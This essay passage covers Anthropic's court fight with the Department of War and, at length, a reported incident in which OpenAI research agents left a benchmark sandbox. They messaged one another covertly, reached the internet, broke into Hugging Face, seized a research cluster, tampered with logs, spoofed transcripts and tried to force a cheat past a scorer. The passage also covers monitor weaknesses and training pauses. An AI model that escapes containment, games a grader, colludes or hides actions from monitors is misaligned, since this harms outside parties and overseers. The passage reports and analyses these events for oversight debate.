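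On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case against the Department of War (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

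### What each side could compel

The government could take business away from Anthropic but could not make it sign. The surviving designation keeps Claude out of defence contracts, though contractors may use it for other work, and Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in sales because of the affair. Because the government chose the designation over the Defense Production Act, no court has had to decide whether the Act can force a company to hand over an AI model on the government's terms.

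Anthropic could withhold its signature and its future models, and it could sue. It could afford to because it had plenty of other customers. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, mentions that Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, while the designation was still in force.

Both sides could walk away because both had alternatives. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If one company's AI were years ahead of the rest, the government would have no second supplier and would be much more tempted to carry out Hegseth's other threat. There was a hint of this in April. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, only weeks after the President had told every agency to stop using the company's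 products.

Anthropic's only leverage over a customer that already has a copy of its model is access to the next one. A very fast takeoff would increase that leverage, because the next model matters more if it arrives in a month and makes the old one useless. But a government that understood this would have more reason to seize the company early.

The dispute is also evidence about whether the American constitution can restrain a government project, as Aschenbrenner trusts it to. In this case a judge did restrain the President, using evidence that the Department had to produce in open court. Her preliminary injunction came within weeks, but the full judgment took six months, and a judge would have much less evidence to review if the project were classified.

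On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, the company joined Trump, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If a signatory ignored its auditor, the government could respond only as it already had with Anthropic, by using its purchasing power and whatever older laws it could interpret broadly enough to apply.

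An auditor would help most by finding what the company has not noticed, and OpenAI had missed a good deal that summer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to work alone, without internet access, on a test called ExploitGym that measures how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release and was testing under reduced safeguards. The agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Some then looked for answers on other companies' systems.

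| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left the first message during training, then reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident, but the people leading it did not know about the message board |
| 8 July | Restored their messages and internet access after repairs | OpenAI had resumed its tests |
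| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |

OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it the next day. That was nine days after the break-in began and almost ten weeks after the first message. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the police by then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

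The delay is a problem for the fourth assumption as well as the fifth. One team at OpenAI had seen the agents exchanging messages in May, but the people who dealt with the July failure did not know what that team knew. A company can lose control of a machine partly because its teams do not act as a single unit.

OpenAI let three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems, work on its premises for a total of six days. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, gives the report's main figures as about 1,200 agents, more than 70,000 messages and some 700 agents that took part in the attack. The investigators also found that 7 per cent of the transcripts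 they examined were spoofed, so transcripts are not always a reliable record of what an agent did.

The agents had an oddly narrow motive for the attack, which was to get a cheat past the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, explains that within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the program to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI adds that the agents were mistaken about the scoring. They had read about a check that the company's version did not make, so the attack did not improve their results.

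OpenAI blames its training and the test for much of this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among them. The agents rarely gave up, and during training the research model had earned rewards for increasingly elaborate cheating. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. One of them hesitated until another agent posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline.

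OpenAI built these agents and gave them their task, but no human directed the attack. Hugging Face could defend its own servers, but only OpenAI could end the agents' runs, and only after it understood what was happening. A superintelligence might use the weeks before anyone noticed to make itself impossible to switch off. These agents were far from capable of this. They ignored one another's requests, got in one another's way, and left a lot of readable reasoning for the investigators to find.

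### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI then showed that a leading developer can still pause its training. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to the training that prepares models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

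In September a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the second pause in three months and links it to agents that had probed government websites. During the pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

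This is evidence against the view that a company in a race can never stop. However, OpenAI lost little by stopping. Eleven days is less than a quarter of the seven weeks that a leading model has typically stayed in first place, and by 17 November the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was in the top two on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI also made these decisions itself, so they don't show what anyone could do about an unwilling company. A six-month halt while Anthropic and Google carried on would be a harder test.

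### Slipping control or faults that people can fix

Those who think the builders are already losing control can point out that the victim noticed the attack before the developer recognised its own agents. The agents also regained access within days of the first repair, and this behaviour had become more common during training. Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that in her personal view the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces goals nobody chose, which fits the incident reasonably well, although the goal here was only a score on a test.

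The other reading is that OpenAI ran a dangerous test carelessly. It gave the agents impossible tasks with no acceptable way to give up, removed some of the usual safeguards and ran them alongside software with security holes. OpenAI can change all of these conditions. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. On this view the incident resembles an industrial accident, after which engineers find the causes and write better rules.

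The evidence since August is mixed, but OpenAI seems to have become much better at noticing escapes. In the summer it took almost ten weeks to understand what its agents were doing, but in September it stopped training at about the time of the escape. It also set teams of agents to break out of its systems, and reported that it had found no route to the internet that they "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*).

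Containing the agents has gone less well. In the same exercise, the agents found previously unknown flaws and used them to escape and move between systems. OpenAI fixed those flaws before it resumed training on 1 October, but it had already made repairs in July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood, published on 22 October, found more weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

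The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The number is partly the result of a more thorough search, so it does not prove that the behaviour is getting worse, but it makes the Hugging Face incident hard to treat as a single accident. Interpreting the incident as an accident is safest while developers detect such activity sooner than agents learn to hide it, and most of the evidence that developers are doing so comes from OpenAI.

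According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators with deep access to the developer's systems to examine such incidents and check whether the planned fixes would remove the causes. It says a full investigation could take weeks or months.
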